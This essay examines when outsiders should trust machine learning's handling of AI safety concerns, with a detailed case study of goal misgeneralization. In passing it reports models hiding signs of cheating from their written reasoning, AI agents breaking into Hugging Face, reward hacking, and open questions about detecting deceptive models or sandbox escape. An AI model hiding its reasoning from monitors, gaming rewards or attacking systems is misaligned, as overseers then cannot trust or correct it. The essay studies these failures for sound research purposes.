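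The argument fits some of what has happened in machine learning. Researchers who properly re-run an old method or break someone else's defence help everyone who relies on the results, but have often received little credit. That would explain why researchers proposed many more fixes than they tested. There are some rewards, though. A re-run of reinforcement learning methods won an award, and companies lose customers over failures that customers can see.

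This argument is also too easy to make, because every institution has some bad incentive. Yudkowsky himself warns in a later chapter, *Living in an inadequate world*, that some readers will find one such defect and conclude every time that they can do better. To be convincing, someone making the argument has to identify who could solve the problem and explain why each of them gains nothing by solving it.

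The LessWrong user Vladimir_M proposed two simpler tests in 2011. The first is whether the field still has interesting problems that a competent person can solve. If it doesn't, its members still have careers to maintain and may produce work that only looks like progress. The second is whether ideology or money gives people a reason to prefer one conclusion. He considered this kind of bias the more serious defect, and he thought macroeconomics failed both tests.

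Machine learning as a whole has plenty of solvable problems, but for years it has had few good options on adversarial examples. Researchers have kept proposing defences that don't work, as the first test would predict. The second test counts against safety claims from companies with a product to sell.

Some of the comments on the post were better than its rules. One commenter pointed out that nobody can test the rules without already knowing which fields are sound, so one can only compare the results with other people's opinions. Another said that the rules don't separate how far to believe a field from how much progress it is making. A field can be stuck and still be right about what it knows, as in Vladimir_M's own example of historical linguistics. Linguists can't say how old the oldest language families are, and they reject unsound methods of dating them.

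A third commenter had once suspected climate scientists of exaggerating to get funding, which is the kind of motive the second test covers. After working through several of the sceptics' main arguments, the commenter concluded that the scientists were right on every one. A field's interest in the answer is a reason to check its work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong.

Critics of a field have interests too. Safety organisations raise money from people who think the danger is serious, and someone who has predicted disaster for 20 years would find it embarrassing to be wrong. Critics also miss things. One commenter recalled a LessWrong discussion of a supposedly new idea about how AI systems could learn values, which had already appeared in a doctoral thesis from about 2003. Another complained that most research on neural networks was poor and that appealing metaphors hid how little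 the methods achieved, but neural networks have since become the basis of nearly every leading AI system.

Checking a critic's record is no easier than checking a field's. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* is about how much weight people should give Yudkowsky's forecasts. After a long discussion with readers, its author wrote that the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky needed to be either defended more fully or removed.

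### Whether developers will fix problems as they appear

Rohin Shah gave a more specific reason for trusting the field. In August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah guessed very roughly that there was a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by acting against people, even without further effort from those working on long-term risks. This figure did not account for other researchers' opinions. According to Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah's main reason was that AI would improve fairly gradually and researchers would correct safety problems as they came up.

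Most engineering makes products safer by finding faults and fixing them. Carmakers crash test cars, change the design when they find faults, and recall cars that turn out to be unsafe. For this to work for AI, a failure has to appear in a system too weak to do great harm, somebody has to recognise it, the developer has to have a reason to fix it, and the fix has to keep working as systems improve.

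The record supports some of these steps better than others. Researchers had plenty of warning about specification gaming, but the general problem was still there 28 years after the bicycle paper. The fix for overconfident image classifiers didn't carry over to language models. For chatbots that misunderstand ordinary requests, all four steps seem to have worked.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 is evidence for both sides. As Shah would expect, there were warnings from May onwards, and the damage was repairable. But OpenAI didn't act on the warnings in time. If the same thing happened with a system that could do irreparable damage, it would be too late to correct the problem afterwards.

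Some failures may also come without useful warning. If a model can't get out of its test environment, we learn nothing about whether it would leave if it could. A fix may hide a failure without removing it, as when Anthropic's further training improved a model's behaviour only in casual conversation, or when OpenAI's models learned to keep signs of cheating out of their written reasoning.

Shah's argument is therefore strongest for failures that are visible, frequent and easy to recover from, and weakest for failures that require a very capable system or that the system has learned to conceal. The latter include the failures that most worry Shah's opponents. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest giving little weight to anyone's confidence about whether dangerous forms of these failures will appear in future systems.

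### What a field's silence proves

Sometimes the field has said nothing about a concern, and people take this as a sign that there is nothing to worry about. Bayes' rule shows how much the silence is worth. Let *p* be the probability that the concern is real before one considers the silence, *r* the chance that the field would have flagged it if it were real, and *f* the chance that the field would have flagged it if it were not. Then

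probability that it is real, given silence = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

With made-up values of 30 percent for *p*, 60 percent for *r* and 10 percent for *f*, this is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63), or 16 percent, so silence cuts the probability almost in half. If the field flags only 20 percent of real concerns, the result is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.63), or about 28 percent, which is close to the original 30 percent. The table keeps *p* and *f* the same and also shows the probability if the field does flag the concern.

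| Chance that the field flags a real concern | Probability after silence | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 80% |
| 60% | 16% | 72% |
| 20% | 28% | 46% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, the field is equally likely to flag a real concern and an unreal one, so whether it flags a concern is no evidence of whether the concern is real.

People often say "Researchers already know about that" to reassure someone. It means the field has flagged the concern, which on these numbers usually makes the concern more likely to be real, so it is reassuring only if there is also evidence that a fix works.

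The value of *r*, the chance that a real problem would have been reported, depends mostly on whether anyone has looked for it. If a careful search finds and reports a real problem 80 percent of the time, and nobody reports one without searching, then an *r* of 60 percent requires a 75 percent chance that somebody searched, while an *r* of 20 percent requires only a 25 percent chance. The number of researchers in the field doesn't directly affect *r*, because ten thousand people who each assume that somebody else has checked provide no more evidence than one person who assumes the same.

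There may also have been nothing to find yet. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports that Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, thought the evidence then didn't justify confident pessimism. So people's lack of worry then didn't prove that they would stay unworried as AI got closer to human ability. If a failure appears only in more capable systems, even a diligent field would have a low *r* until those systems exist.

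A field's failure to report a problem is stronger evidence that none exists when its researchers have looked for one. Most researchers whose code had the random-number fault in PyTorch had no reason to check for it, so the lack of reports from them was almost no evidence that their code was free of it. HAWK's reviewers were trying to break it, so their failure to find a serious attack was real evidence that it was secure, even though it turned out not to be.

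## A procedure for checking a single concern

Someone without technical training can learn a good deal about what a field has looked for, and how hard it has looked, by asking eight questions about one concern at a time. The early questions mostly require only a search engine, while the later ones require reading how researchers ran a test.

### The questions

1. What exactly fails, and under what conditions? The concern has to be a specific failure mode, such as a program that reads X-rays getting worse at a hospital it hasn't seen before. The paper or incident report that first described the failure usually states the conditions.

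2. What does the field call it? Researchers may have studied the failure for years under another name, in which case a search for the wrong words finds nothing. Survey articles and the "related work" sections of papers often list the alternatives.

3. Has anyone measured it? Without a measurement, nobody can tell whether a fix has helped. Benchmarks, audits and leaderboards are the places to look. It's also worth checking what score a system would get by luck.

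4. Is there a claimed fix? If there isn't, "we're working on it" means only that the field has noticed the problem. Fixes appear in papers that introduce new methods and in the reports that developers publish with new models.

5. Has someone with no stake in the fix tried to break it? Inventors tend to test for the failures they already had in mind. Re-tests, published critiques and competitions can answer this, and comparing the lists of authors shows how independent the testers were.

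6. Did the test match the feared conditions in scale, autonomy and opponent? A fix may work in a small model that answers one question at a time, but fail in a large one that works alone for hours. It may also prevent accidents without stopping an attacker. The methods section of a paper should give the model, the length of the tasks and what any attacker knew.

7. Would developers lose money if the problem went unfixed, and would they notice in time? Companies have good reason to fix what their customers can see, but the loss may come too late to prevent the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Recalls, incident reports and company disclosures show who noticed earlier failures, and when.

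8. Is the evidence about current systems? A fix can stop being relevant when the field moves to a new kind of system, and so can a failure. The model names and dates in the test should be close to those in the developer's latest report.

### What the answers justify

It makes sense to defer to mainstream machine learning when outsiders have tried to break a fix on current systems, under conditions like those that raise the concern, and have failed. It can also make sense without any published test if the failure is frequent, easy for customers to notice and easy to recover from, as when a chatbot misunderstands an ordinary request.

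If the only evidence of a solution is a large number of papers, a high score on the inventor's own test, or a fix that worked only under easier conditions, the field hasn't settled the matter. The concern may still be a false alarm, but whoever is asking still has to judge how likely and serious the problem is instead of deferring to the field.

A specialist may be needed to decide whether the field's name for a problem covers the failure in question, how to interpret conflicting results from two competent tests, or whether a result from a small model would hold for a large one. A narrow question, such as "What test would have found this, and who has run it?", will probably get a more useful reply than "Should I be worried?" People who have tested other researchers' fixes are better placed to answer than people promoting their own.

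### A correct reward and a wrong goal

A developer might reward exactly the right behaviour and still get a system with the wrong goal if pursuing that goal earns the same rewards during training. The field has studied this concern under several names.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only way to score is to reach the coin, which is worth 10 points. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on randomly generated levels that all had the coin at the far right. When they put the coin in random places, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently.

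The reward was correct, because only the coin earned points. But "get the coin" and "go to the right" worked equally well in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. This differs from specification gaming because the CoinRun program scored badly, whereas the circling boat scored well. The program scored badly only after the coin had moved, so the problem didn't show up in its training scores.

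The program might have learned to look for the wall at the end of the level instead of learning to go right. To test this, the researchers made the wall passable. The program reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. However, the part of the program that estimated how well the game was going gave its highest ratings just in front of the wall. That part and the part that chose the moves had learned different goals, both wrong, although they were trained on the same correct reward.

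The third question, about measurement, needs care here because a program that just runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), which proposes a fix, reports that a normally trained program got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while the paper's baseline program got it in 55.50 percent. The difference could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so the higher figure may not be evidence of partial success.

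### Related work under other names

People worried about advanced AI have discussed this problem publicly since at least 2016, under names such as "optimization daemons" and "inner alignment". Langosco and colleagues first called it "objective robustness failure", then adopted "goal misgeneralization" from a DeepMind team. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues described "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant can book a flight but picks the wrong destination.

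The newer name, goal misgeneralization, has spread. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses how its method relates to goal misgeneralization, although the research didn't start from that idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the CoinRun paper. So the field has noticed the problem, but much of the relevant evidence is older and uses other terms.

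Distribution shift is the broadest of these terms. It covers CoinRun, because the coin moves, but it also covers any drop in accuracy on newly collected photographs. So we can't infer from the field's work on distribution shift that anyone has dealt with wrong goals.

A closer match is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that works in the training data but not elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect model).

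A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana data had just 39 cases of pneumonia, so the AUC there could be from about 0.75 to 0.89, but even 0.89 is lower than 0.931.

The reason seems to be that 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH. About 91 percent of the pneumonia cases in the combined data therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the other X-rays came from the NIH. Given a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, a program that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs, would rank the pair correctly with probability 0.91 × 0.80, or about 0.73. In another quarter of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital system.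 These pairs count as half right, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this.

A separate network could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. That proves the clue was available, not that the pneumonia network used it. The researchers therefore built training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each place. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. When it was ten times as common at one as at the other, the network's score improved at home but not in Indiana. (Zech and colleagues write about "confounding", so a search for "shortcut learning" could easily miss their paper.)

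The third term is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training method as underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use. The team, most of whom worked at Google, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting numbers. Accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely helped predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

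The team found the same pattern in ten copies of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on pictures from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data, though there were only 287 of those pictures.

CoinRun is a better example of underspecification than of the problem in the hospital example. The pneumonia network scored higher on its usual test by recognising the hospital, so a network that used only the lungs would have seemed worse. In CoinRun, a program that pursued the coin would have scored just as well as one that simply moved to the right, so the usual test could not distinguish them.

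This older research explains much of why systems learn wrong goals and how to look for the problem by testing models under conditions missing from the training data. But most of it measures how much accuracy falls, and it generally doesn't distinguish systems that become incompetent from systems that competently pursue the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows why this distinction matters. The researchers studied a program that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated world. During training, it could follow a guide that knew the order. When the researchers turned the program's view upside down, it got stuck and did little harm. When they replaced the guide with one that always went the wrong way, the program followed it skilfully from one penalty to the next and scored far worse than a program moving at random.

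They also found the problem in Gopher, a language model, without training it on rewards. They showed it ten example sums, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Apparently it had picked up the goal of asking at least one question.

### Claimed fixes and how well they work

The simplest fix is more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the program became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues also varied the coin's position, which prevented the problem.

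A developer has to know which features to vary. The coin's fixed position is obvious in hindsight, but real training data has many features that never change. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the pandemic to arrange its user's social life. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what the user prefers, and nobody would have noticed the difference until the pandemic changed those preferences in 2020.

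The 2 percent figure doesn't hold for other games either. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained programs to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese, which was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the programs learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of the mazes. About 10 percent was also needed in a game with keys and chests, while 1 percent was enough in a third game.

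The paper proves why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of mazes. A program that always goes to the corner can lose at most 0.01 points on average, because it does as well as possible in the other 99 percent. Training rarely finds the best program, so it may produce this one instead.

The proposed remedy is to train on the mazes where the program has the most regret, which is defined as

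regret = best possible score in this maze − the program's score

The corner-seeking program's regret can reach 1 in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, even though its average loss is only 0.01. A method that searches for high regret will therefore find those mazes and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the problem.

The practical versions usually helped, but each version that estimated the best possible score failed when the informative mazes were rare enough. In the game with keys and chests, one of these versions did worse than standard training. The strongest version worked even when only one maze in 100,000 was informative, but it calculated the best possible score exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. All versions also rely on the reward being correct in the unusual cases. Abdel Sadek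 and colleagues call the problem open.

A more recent approach is to predict which goal a system will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained programs to find a particular coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of them again with a different object. Finally, they tested all 276 possible pairs of objects, putting one pair in each maze and recording which object the programs went to first.

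The programs had fairly consistent preferences. A simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the favourite in about 90 percent of the others. Preferences from the first round of training often survived the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded, and reversing the order of the rounds could change the result. This may be relevant to chatbots, since their developers also train them in stages, but we can't assume that results from small mazes carry over.

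Shape usually mattered more than colour in these experiments. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in another maze, where a program trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young's method predicts the preferences of their own programs well, but given this contrast, such predictions should be extended to other programs with care.

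### Whether to defer on wrong goals

The answers so far don't justify deferring. Researchers have described the failure precisely, measured it in games and proposed several fixes, but there has been little independent testing. Different teams have tried varied training, but David Krueger co-wrote both the CoinRun paper and the 2025 paper, and the regret experiments come from the team that proposed using regret for this purpose.

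The tests also fall well short of the feared conditions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to make language model agents safer, considers methods that grade each step of a model's reasoning. The evidence for these methods comes mainly from mathematics problems and doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective through a long task.

Commercial pressure should help with some cases, because customers will soon complain if a company's assistant books flights to the wrong city. But a wrong goal will draw no complaints while the assistant still behaves perfectly, and by the time conditions change and the problem shows, many people may depend on the system.

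It is also hard to tell how common the problem is in real products. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may produce a system with the wrong goal whenever the training data fits two different goals, but it does not establish how often this happens. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the failure, so those examples provide little evidence of its frequency.

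Outsiders usually can't see the rewards, either. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, once gave detailed advice on shoplifting. The model may have learned a wrong goal from correct ratings. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so some may have rewarded such advice, in which case the ratings were wrong.

A specialist could help with that gap. Shah and colleagues suggest varying, one at a time, the features that never changed during training and counting how often the system pursues a different goal. One could ask the specialist whether anyone has done this with a current agent, and on how many features.

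### Two complaints about vocabulary

Searching under the field's own names assumes that people can translate a concern without losing what matters. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks that safety researchers lost a lot this way. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, argues that they spent too much effort recasting their ideas in terms that machine learning researchers would accept. (An ontology here is the set of basic concepts that a group thinks with.)

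Ngo recalls that even giving an AI an instruction in plain language once made little sense in machine learning, where developers were supposed to specify goals through rewards. Language models later made such instructions ordinary. Ngo thinks safety researchers' concepts turned out to describe these models better than mainstream machine learning's did, and that safety researchers should have given the mainstream concepts less attention.

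Goal misgeneralization is one of Ngo's main examples of a harmful translation. The name suggests that there is a correct way to generalise and that the system missed it. Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that "correct generalization" isn't well defined. The yellow line example supports this, because training never showed whether colour or shape mattered. Choosing the yellow gem is therefore a mistake only if the designer meant the system to seek lines.

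But machine learning already had a reasonable word for that problem. D'Amour and colleagues' "underspecification" means that the training data and the usual test don't determine which of several models is right. That word expresses Ngo's point better than the term safety researchers made up for it. Ngo also concedes that machine learning researchers are good at pushing people to be precise and to read earlier work, and says that putting one other idea into their terms may have helped research on it. Ngo criticises current safety vocabulary too, including "scheming", as vague or confused, though one commenter replied that researchers don't use that word as crudely as Ngo suggests.

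Stephen Casper made nearly the opposite complaint in 2023. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, he argued that safety researchers who study the inside of neural networks have reinvented or renamed existing work. For example, they wrote about "polysemanticity" and "superposition", where one part of a network responds to several unrelated things. Other researchers had studied much the same thing as "entanglement" since at least 2012, so the two groups worked on the same problem without making full use of each other's results.

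Casper also says that detecting deception in a model is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden fault that somebody has planted. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. One commenter thought Casper's comparison was a big stretch. A trojan makes a model behave very differently when it sees a certain cue, but deceptive behaviour may look much like honest behaviour, and whether it counts as deception depends partly on the reasoning behind it. Other commenters thought Casper had overstated how much had been reinvented, or that looking at an old idea in a new way can be useful.

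Casper and Ngo could both be right about their best examples. Someone who searches only for safety researchers' terms may conclude that nobody has worked on a problem when hundreds of people have, and someone who finds a similar term in machine learning may mistake a solution to a related problem for a solution to the original one. A matching name is a good place to start reading, but the conditions have to match too. For example, a trojan detector that looks for planted cues does little to address concerns about a model that nobody has tampered with.

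### The same questions asked of earlier cases

The table applies the eight questions to four concerns as they stood on particular dates. The answers about money are rough judgements.

| Question | Adversarial examples, December 2017 | Specification gaming, December 2018 | Contamination, December 2023 | Test set reuse, December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What fails? | A small, chosen change makes an image model wrong | A system scores well by an unintended route | Training on test questions raises the score | Repeated use of one test set makes models look better than they are |
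| What is it called? | Adversarial examples, evasion attacks | Specification gaming, reward hacking | Contamination, overlap | Adaptive overfitting |
| Has anyone measured it? | Yes | Hardly, beyond collecting cases | Partly, by matching text | Yes, on new pictures and in 120 competitions |
| Is there a claimed fix? | Many | A proven one, for added rewards only | Filtering the training data | A final test set for one-time use |
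| Have outsiders tried to break it? | Yes, and most detectors failed | The proof holds but leaves out wrong objectives | Yes, and reworded questions got through | Yes, and model rankings hardly changed |
| Did the test match the feared conditions? | Only for small changes to pictures | No, mostly games and simulations | Partly, since most training data was secret | Yes, for large test sets |
| Would developers lose money and notice in time? | Probably not, while attacks were rare | Only if customers could see the failure | No, because a leak raises scores | Partly, if models disappointed users |
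| Is the evidence about current systems? | Yes | Yes, for programs of that time | For a few models | Yes, for image models |
| Verdict on that date | Don't defer | Don't defer | Don't defer | Defer if the test set is large |
| What happened later | Two of nine defences held in a 2018 re-test | AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 | OpenAI withdrew its support from two coding benchmarks in 2026 | A related risk proved partly real in 2025 |

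All four verdicts look good in hindsight, but the table only illustrates the procedure and isn't evidence that it works, because the questions draw on these same cases. The verdicts also look good partly because of the dates chosen. In December 2017, the verdict on test set reuse would have been not to defer, although the field was mostly right. The procedure checks whether a field has good evidence for its confidence, and a field can be right without that evidence.

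A fair test would need concerns that weren't used to write the questions. Someone could take every failure mode in a published list, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, record the eight answers for each, and check several years later which verdicts were right.
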